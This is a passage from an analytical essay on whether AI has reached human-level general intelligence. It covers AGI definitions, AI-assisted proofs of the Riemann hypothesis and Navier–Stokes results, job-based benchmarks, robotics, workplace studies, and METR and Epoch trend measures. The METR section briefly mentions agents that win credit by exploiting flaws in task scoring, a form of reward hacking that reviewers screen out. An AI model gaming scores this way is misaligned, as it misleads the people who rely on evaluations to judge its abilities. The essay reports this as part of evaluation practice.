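| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly met. The best models master the small games of ARC-AGI-3 |
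| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unclear |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description | Unclear |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not met |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not met |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable, on the strength of results in mathematics |
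| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

Marcus is stricter. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as writing, on the day of Astra's release, that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That was a fair position on the tasks that require consistent quality, because a few good obituaries don't prove that a system never invents facts.

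It is harder to defend on the tenth task now. The bet requires success with all 20 papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics, using theorems already in a formal library. Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, which is surely more difficult than most such papers. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The proof wasn't translated from a paper, but a system that can write it should be able to translate ordinary proofs.

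The same results support a case for the ninth task. The bet requires "paradigm-shifting" discoveries, so judges would have to decide whether settling a famous question in mathematics is enough. They would also have to decide how much Alpöge contributed to the Riemann proof.

Creative writing is the furthest behind. *hurtling through 2026*, a check on earlier predictions, concludes that AI still can't produce ten hours of an original text adventure game as good as a classic of the genre. Pulitzer-calibre fiction is harder still. Brundage could still win the bet if AI failed tasks 7 and 8 but passed all the others. In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance, but AI hadn't yet solved any of these famous problems, so their estimate is a poor guide to his chance today.

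Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The objection has merit, since an ordinary adult would pass four tasks at most, and it is hard to think of anyone who could pass eight. Marcus and Brundage said only that eight successes would be strong evidence for generality, so a score of five wouldn't show that a system lacks it. The bet also allows some tailoring to each task, using perhaps a million dollars of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work. It therefore measures what the technology can do with help, whereas the ten domains measure one model.

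### Whether human-level intelligence is already here

The three instruments give different verdicts on Astra because they set different standards. Levels of AGI compares it with skilled adults but can't place it without human percentiles. The ten-domain score probably puts it well above GPT-5 but below AGI, mainly because of memory. The Marcus-Brundage list requires work that almost no human can do. Such disagreement doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived, because people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about what "AGI" means. Huxiu argues that it does, since a real arrival would end the argument.

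The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made the best-known academic case that machines have already reached general intelligence, in a commentary in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that general intelligence means breadth with enough depth in each area. It doesn't require a human-like mind or perfection, since no human is good at everything. They add that we judge other people to be intelligent from what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, so we should accept the same evidence from machines. That evidence includes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations.

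Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president, goes further, telling Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He means that early language models could already do many things nobody had directly trained them to do.

This is a good answer to critics who reject a system over a single silly failure. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra didn't fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Walsh is probably right, but he was disputing that Astra matches *all* human abilities, which Chen and colleagues don't require. Their argument is weaker on how much depth is enough. Five minutes of conversation is a poor test of whether a system can learn a job, and being unable to learn from experience is a much more serious gap than not knowing a particular subject.

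Forrester's case that AGI is here uses an even lower standard. The consultancy's first stage, "competent" AGI, covers software that works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which might describe much ordinary software. Forrester does identify a real advance in Astra, which wrote its own tools during unfamiliar games, but adds that "the learning dies with the run".

Marcus holds that language models are "deeply flawed imitators", a phrase from a talk quoted in R&D World. In his view, they reproduce patterns in their training data, and people mistake the result for understanding. His best argument is about reliability. A model that has learned to imitate should do well on anything that resembles its training data and fail unpredictably elsewhere. He says he has been documenting such failures since 1998, and the everyday traps that still catch some models fit this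 pattern. His definition of AGI, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), includes "reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", so a model that performs brilliantly but erratically doesn't meet it.

But imitation doesn't explain the newest results well. Nobody had written a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. Reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, not just from imitating text. Marcus has partly adjusted to this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model a genuine advance and finds it "extraordinarily" vindicating that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays, as he had long said AI should. His claim is now narrower than calling the models imitators, and much better. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability to build symbolic models is, and he expects many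 problems with open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the term AGI. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general because we can't imagine the problems we can't solve. Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis is more convincing here, since nobody needs a machine that solves every conceivable problem. Even if LeCun is right about the word, we can still ask whether machines match us at the tasks we do.

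LeCun's more substantial objection is to language models themselves, which he argues learn too little about the physical world from text. He points out that a young child has taken in a comparable amount of data to a language model's training text through the eyes alone. LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded a company to develop "world models", which learn to predict how an abstract description of a scene will change, without predicting every word or pixel. A planner can then use these predictions to compare possible actions.

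He also has a mathematical argument against producing long answers one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreparably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, the chance of an error-free output is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. The calculation is right, but it assumes that errors can't be corrected. A reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back, and an agent can run a check after each step. The Riemann proof reached 17 million lines, which would have been impossible if every error had been permanent.

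LeCun could fairly answer that mathematics is unusual, because a computer can check each line of a proof. Nobody has an equivalent program for a marketing plan or a difficult conversation with a patient. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, today's uneven capability profile would reflect which tasks are easy to check, and more training of the same kind could improve models where they are already strong without fixing their weaknesses.

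## AI in actual research and paid work

In 2026, AI's results are broadly strongest in mathematics and weaker in laboratories, offices and homes. This fits the idea that AI does best where a computer can check its answers. But the evidence from offices and homes is older, so some of the contrast may be out of date.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

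ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only where the real part of its input *s* is 1/2.

The zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a standard estimate. Below a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. A zero with real part β contributes an error that grows roughly like x^β. If every β is 1/2, the error never grows much faster than √x.

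On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists the result. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had never expected to see even this weaker result in his lifetime. The full hypothesis puts a much tighter limit on the error in estimating how many primes there are up to *x*. When *x* is 10^24, x^(7/8) is 10^21 and x^(1/2) is 10^12, so the limit is about a billion times tighter. Levent Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude, on November 20.

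Alpöge built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, where the task comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. His method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero *m* times over at each one. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if there are *N* solutions,

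N × m ≤ d

If the degree is 1,000 and *m* = 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. Stepanov used derivatives to show that the zeros repeat, and whole numbers have no exact equivalent of derivatives.

Alpöge substituted a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates some of the missing repetition. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, suggesting √X links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge singles this out as the line that will make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

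Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step account of the argument by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simpler case of whole numbers, a number divisible by 2^100 is either zero or at least 2^100 in size, so proving that it is smaller proves that it is zero.

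### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every deduction. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the theorem as written, but people still have to check that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra assumption. The communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof within a day.

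They also guarded against faults in the checking software. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. They worked from an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. These checks leave no serious doubt that the hypothesis is true.

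Alpöge wrote that a version of the proof in ordinary prose had passed 250,000 pages, then admitted on November 23 that this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The code was in fact about seven times the size of Mathlib, but ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument uses only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of which nobody had yet put into Lean.

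On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines. Claude wrote all the code under their direction. Their method was to replace each definition with its full content, look for shortcuts in the resulting long, flat argument, and then condense it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland of MIT each checked the short version and found no errors.

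Understanding the proof is taking longer. The New York University mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, objects that mathematics is about asking why, "and this doesn't answer it at all". Written accounts of more than a thousand pages, produced largely with AI, appeared within days. Radziwiłł's objection is a good one about what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't affect whether the machine's proof is correct.

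### How much the mathematician steered

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that a true AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. Alpöge's guidance was substantial. He had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, and he found a simple setting in which two different ideas could be combined, then led Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem.

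After that, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and he warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He can't have dictated steps he doesn't yet understand. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz credited both, calling the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

Claude had much less help in an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a long-standing bound connected with the hypothesis. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the instructions were to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and, after a first run failed, to "believe in yourself". Claude coordinated about 60 copies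 of itself for a day and a half and wrote 31 million tokens, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

So Claude produced a new result with encouragement, and the full proof after about six weeks of work with an expert. This supports Marcus, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because by October Alpöge and Claude could also draw on new ideas from OpenAI's results, which open the timeline in his note. A fair test would give Claude the same results without Alpöge's help.

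Marcus also complained that a proof of 250,000 pages is hardly elegant. He wrote this the day before Alpöge admitted the joke, and the short version has since made the complaint much weaker.

The proof is also evidence about abduction because, unlike the answers to most benchmark questions, it was new to everyone. Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, told AFP that he doubted any human had come close to finding this argument. Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a different proof of about 940 pages without AI, but he says it is far from ready. Alpöge supplied the guiding analogy, so he and Claude share the discovery, but Claude did much more than choose among known explanations.

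### Where Navier–Stokes stands

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f and ∇·u = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity and *f* any outside force. The prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. Under the official statement, showing a breakdown caused by a smooth outside force counts as solving the problem.

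OpenAI announced such a breakdown on September 8. Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* reports that the effort took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that putting the proof into a checkable form and verifying it took another 17 hours.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own papers on forced fluid equations the same day. In August they had published a computer-checked proof of breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI cited their work, so its agents' proof may have drawn partly on human ideas. The two sides also disputed credit. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, and Bubeck called the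 allegations "false and inflammatory".

On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Their work is at an earlier stage than OpenAI's, which settled the version with a force. *Levent Alpöge ne yaptı?* (2026) describes an unpolished draft that, at the time of the announcement, still lacked the numerical certificate needed to confirm the result.

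### Four thousand problems and 722 manuscripts

Famous proofs are selected successes, so a single announcement doesn't show how many other problems the same system failed to solve. OpenAI's October release is unusually informative because we know that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts. These form 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

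Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of about 9%. OpenAI left out results it considered too minor, which makes the figure too low. It also counted partial progress, which makes the figure too high as a measure of problems solved. Even so, the model probably produced nothing publishable on most of what it tried.

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, far less steering than Alpöge gave Claude. The exceptions included the work on the zeta function. But OpenAI did not release the prompts or the model, and Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat the claim as unverified until others can repeat it.

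A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. Together these are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that counts only the problems found in a quick internal audit. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a computer-checkable version at that point, and those are safe from sign errors. The error rate among the rest won't be known until people or computers have checked them.

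In early December, the LessWrong writer djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It finds that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four.

According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Sceptics had suggested that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. In July, Alpöge and Claude found one that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that this counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" because machines can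 easily search through more polynomials than people can, which was a fair comment on one result.

Some also suspected that the famous problems AI solved were just the ones that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, replies that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A problem named beforehand is much better evidence than one chosen after AI has solved it.

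### Superhuman in one domain?

The best AI systems of late 2026 are superhuman at finding proofs by any ordinary standard. No mathematician has worked across so many fields so fast, and the profession as a whole never resolved leading problems at this rate. The systems are still some way short of doing everything a mathematician does. People chose most of the problems and are now working out which of the new ideas matter and how to explain them.

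Checkable answers help in two ways. As with reasoning models generally, developers can reward a system for correct results during training. A checker also lets a system make many attempts and keep only the one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Without a checker, someone would have to find the roughly three correct proofs among 297 wrong ones.

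A checker doesn't make a problem easy, however. Mathematicians have been able to recognise a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, but random attempts would never have produced one. The system's ideas must be good enough to make *p* more than negligible. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively. If he is right, the domain of superhuman ability is much wider than mathematics, though it still excludes work whose quality depends on judgement or takes years to become clear.

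Protein design is an intermediate case because the test is a laboratory experiment, which is slower and more expensive than running Lean. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins through reasoning and code. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

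Even an 11% success rate is useful. If designs succeeded independently, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. But specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so GPT-6.2 did not do all the work, and a protein that binds still needs much more development before it could become a medicine. The result shows that a general model can contribute to laboratory science. It doesn't show that the model surpasses human scientists, because the 11% figure doesn't tell us how well human designers would have done on the same targets.

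### Tests built from paid jobs

Most paid work has no equivalent of Lean, so designers of job tests rely on human judges or detailed scoring rules. Four tests show how much the result depends on which method they use.

In October 2026, Cognition, a company that sells AI coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades an AI's changes to software on whether the project's maintainers would accept them. This is a stricter standard than whether the code runs. Agents' Last Exam uses realistic office tasks.

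OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between AI and people. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals then compared an AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI on 240 whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animation, architecture and game design. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's.

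| Test | System and date | Score | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 49.1% | Graded on whether maintainers would accept the change |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 59.3% | Score on office tasks |
| GDPval | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 83.0% | As good as or better than the expert's work |
| Remote Labor Index | Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | Acceptable in place of the freelancer's work |

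Manus is several generations behind the systems in the first two rows, so its score doesn't show what agents could do by December 2026. But the difference in dates doesn't fully explain the gap between the last two rows. When GDPval came out in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. A month later, systems of the same generation completed almost none of the freelance projects.

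Differences between the tasks explain most of this. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model produces one document or a small set of them. A project in the Remote Labor Index took the freelancer 29 hours on average and often involved video, sound or three-dimensional models. A single broken file or missing scene could make the whole delivery unacceptable. The GDPval paper acknowledges that its tasks leave out finding out what a client wants and revising a draft after criticism. An employee who couldn't do those things would not keep most of the jobs GDPval covers, even if they were excellent at everything it measures.

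The two newest scores are harder to compare with human work. A maintainer's approval is a human standard, but maintainers also reject many changes from experienced programmers. Unless we know how often they accept those changes, we can't tell whether a score of 49.1% is well below a good programmer's or close to it. Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam has the same problem.

These tests partly address Larson's complaint about closed worlds, because no answer key defines in advance what a good legal brief looks like. But they still specify the task, whereas in a real job much of the skill is in noticing when the manager has asked for the wrong thing.

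### Robots in homes

A home is the most natural place to test common sense, but language models don't have to work in one. A robot clearing a table has to recognise that a half-full glass belongs to someone who is coming back. It also has to pick the glass up without spilling it, and it can't undo a mistake by starting again.

Robots have begun to do chores in homes they haven't seen before. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained a model on images and text from the web and on data from robots in about a hundred homes and other places, then tested it in new houses. The robot could do tasks such as putting dishes in a sink or clothes in a laundry basket. It succeeded more often as the training data covered more homes, which suggests that it was learning something general about kitchens and bedrooms. It still sometimes failed on details such as unfamiliar drawer handles.

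Longer chores were much harder. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, nearly all of which a person would find easy. The winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

Demonstrations can make robots look more independent than they are. The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot called NEO in October 2025. When Joanna Stern tried it for the *Wall Street Journal* that month, a person wearing a headset was controlling it from another room. 1X said the robot would do more by itself as it gathered data, and human operators would help when it didn't know how to do a job. A video of a robot loading a dishwasher is therefore poor evidence about AI unless the company says whether a person was controlling the robot.

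These results all date from 2025, so they can't establish what robots can do at the end of 2026. They show why progress in language and mathematics need not carry over quickly to robotics. The web has vast amounts of text but very little data on how hard to grip a wet plate, and a robot can't practise in a million real kitchens the way a program can practise on a million proofs. If AGI includes physical skill, as Hassabis holds, the systems that proved theorems in November have not been tested on a large part of what it requires.

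### Measured effects in workplaces

Workplace studies, unlike benchmarks, measure whether people with access to AI get more done. That depends partly on how they use it and how long they spend checking its work.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained most, while the best workers became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. The assistant had learned from the best workers' conversations, so it partly passed their skills on to the others.

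A randomised experiment with programmers had the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software they knew well, and decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The sample is small, and the slowdown is probably out of date because the tools were far weaker than the agents of late 2026. But the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

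The early effects were smaller still across a whole economy. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Two years after ChatGPT's release, their earnings and hours had hardly changed, and the data ruled out average effects of more than about 2%.

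This is weak evidence that AI lacks ability, because adoption lags well behind ability. A company has to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, give it access to private records and reorganise work around it. If checking a report takes nearly as long as writing one, a system that writes good reports saves little time until people trust it enough to check less. A very capable system could therefore exist for years before its effects were clear in wages or output. Strong sales of AI tools are also poor evidence of superhuman ability, since a business may buy a tool that is worse than its staff because it is cheaper.

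## Trend measurements, expert surveys and forecasts

Wages and output respond slowly to new technology, so people usually estimate how near AGI is by measuring how fast AI's abilities are growing and extending the trend, or by asking experts for a date. The dates for enough of these estimates have now passed that we can check how accurate they were.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Models soon score near the top of any one benchmark, and their scores on a harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. This made it impossible to draw a line through several years of progress, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put easy and hard tasks on one scale by measuring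 how long each takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, which range from seconds to many hours of work. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
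3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the probability of success on a task of any length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

We can write such a curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

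| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours |

The first five figures come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, or grown 3.6-fold a year. Since 2023, it has doubled every 130.8 days, or grown almost sevenfold a year.

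A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. Fitting the formula to its 50% and 80% horizons gives a *b* of about 0.84, so the model should succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes. The four-minute figure is only an illustration, since METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure such high reliability.

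GPT-5 fails some tasks consistently rather than at random. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Extending the line to a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the horizon is now *h* hours and doubles every *d* days, it will reach a month in

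d × log₂(167/h)

days. From 16 hours, that takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. At 131 days each, they take about 443 days, which from April 2026 leads to June 2027. The table shows how the date changes with other reasonable starting points.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date for a month-long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 50% success: 16 hours | 131 days | 3.4 | June 2027 |
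| Mythos Preview, 50% success: 16 hours | 197 days | 3.4 | Early 2028 |
| Mythos Preview, 80% success: 3.1 hours | 131 days | 5.8 | Spring 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low estimate: 5 hours | 131 days | 5.1 | November 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high estimate: 66 hours | 131 days | 1.3 | July 2026 |

The last two rows use the ends of METR's confidence interval for a single model, and they are 16 months apart. The interval is wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving few that could show the limits of its abilities. METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

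The trend itself could also speed up or slow down. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons*, links the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which companies have been scaling up from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of their computing budgets, spending on it can't keep growing that fast, so the post predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time could instead shorten if AI speeds up AI research. METR found in 2025 that steady exponential growth fitted the data better than the alternatives it tried, and it has seen no slowdown since. But the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so the good fit doesn't rule out an eventual plateau.

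It is also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean in practice. The people METR times are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. The tasks are mostly about software, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

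The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, once called METR's time-horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. By August 2026 the group had largely changed its mind. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it says that nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

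### What agents do inside AI companies

OpenAI now publishes success rates on its own researchers' work, which is messier than METR's tasks. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers tasks that agents did without help.

| Estimated time for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

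Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The writer Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He says the benchmarks imply a horizon 33 times the OpenAI figure, and that the gap is growing.

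He is right about the level, but the growth depends on which success rate we choose. If we fit a curve of METR's form to OpenAI's four numbers, placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which lies between METR's two rates. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough and extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the table. It suggests that agents are getting much better at long tasks while still failing at a persistent share of short ones.

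Some of those failures may not be the agents' fault. Naam adjusted his OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. But employees also get unclear requests, so removing all of them would make the test less realistic.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

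1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, much as chess ratings can rank players who have never met.

| OpenAI model | Date | Index |
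|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 129 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The scores up to April come from Epoch AI's data, and the last comes from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index rose 16 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, or about 15 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, close to METR's recent rate. But the rule comes from comparing the index with METR's own results, so this isn't independent confirmation.

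The index has no human baseline, so we can't tell from a score of 166 how far a model is from AGI. A single number also can't show differences between fields. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The uncertainty is large for the highest-scoring models. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170, a range equal to almost a year of progress at the current rate.

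Epoch has also tested leading models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six, including the two that top the index, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Models' scores can rise while their work is still unreliable, and OpenAI's data show both.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The intelligence explosion argument depends on whether AI can improve AI. The best measurement from 2025 was evidence against this, since AI slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's randomised experiment. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* adds that the programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster. A later METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to risk having to work without it.

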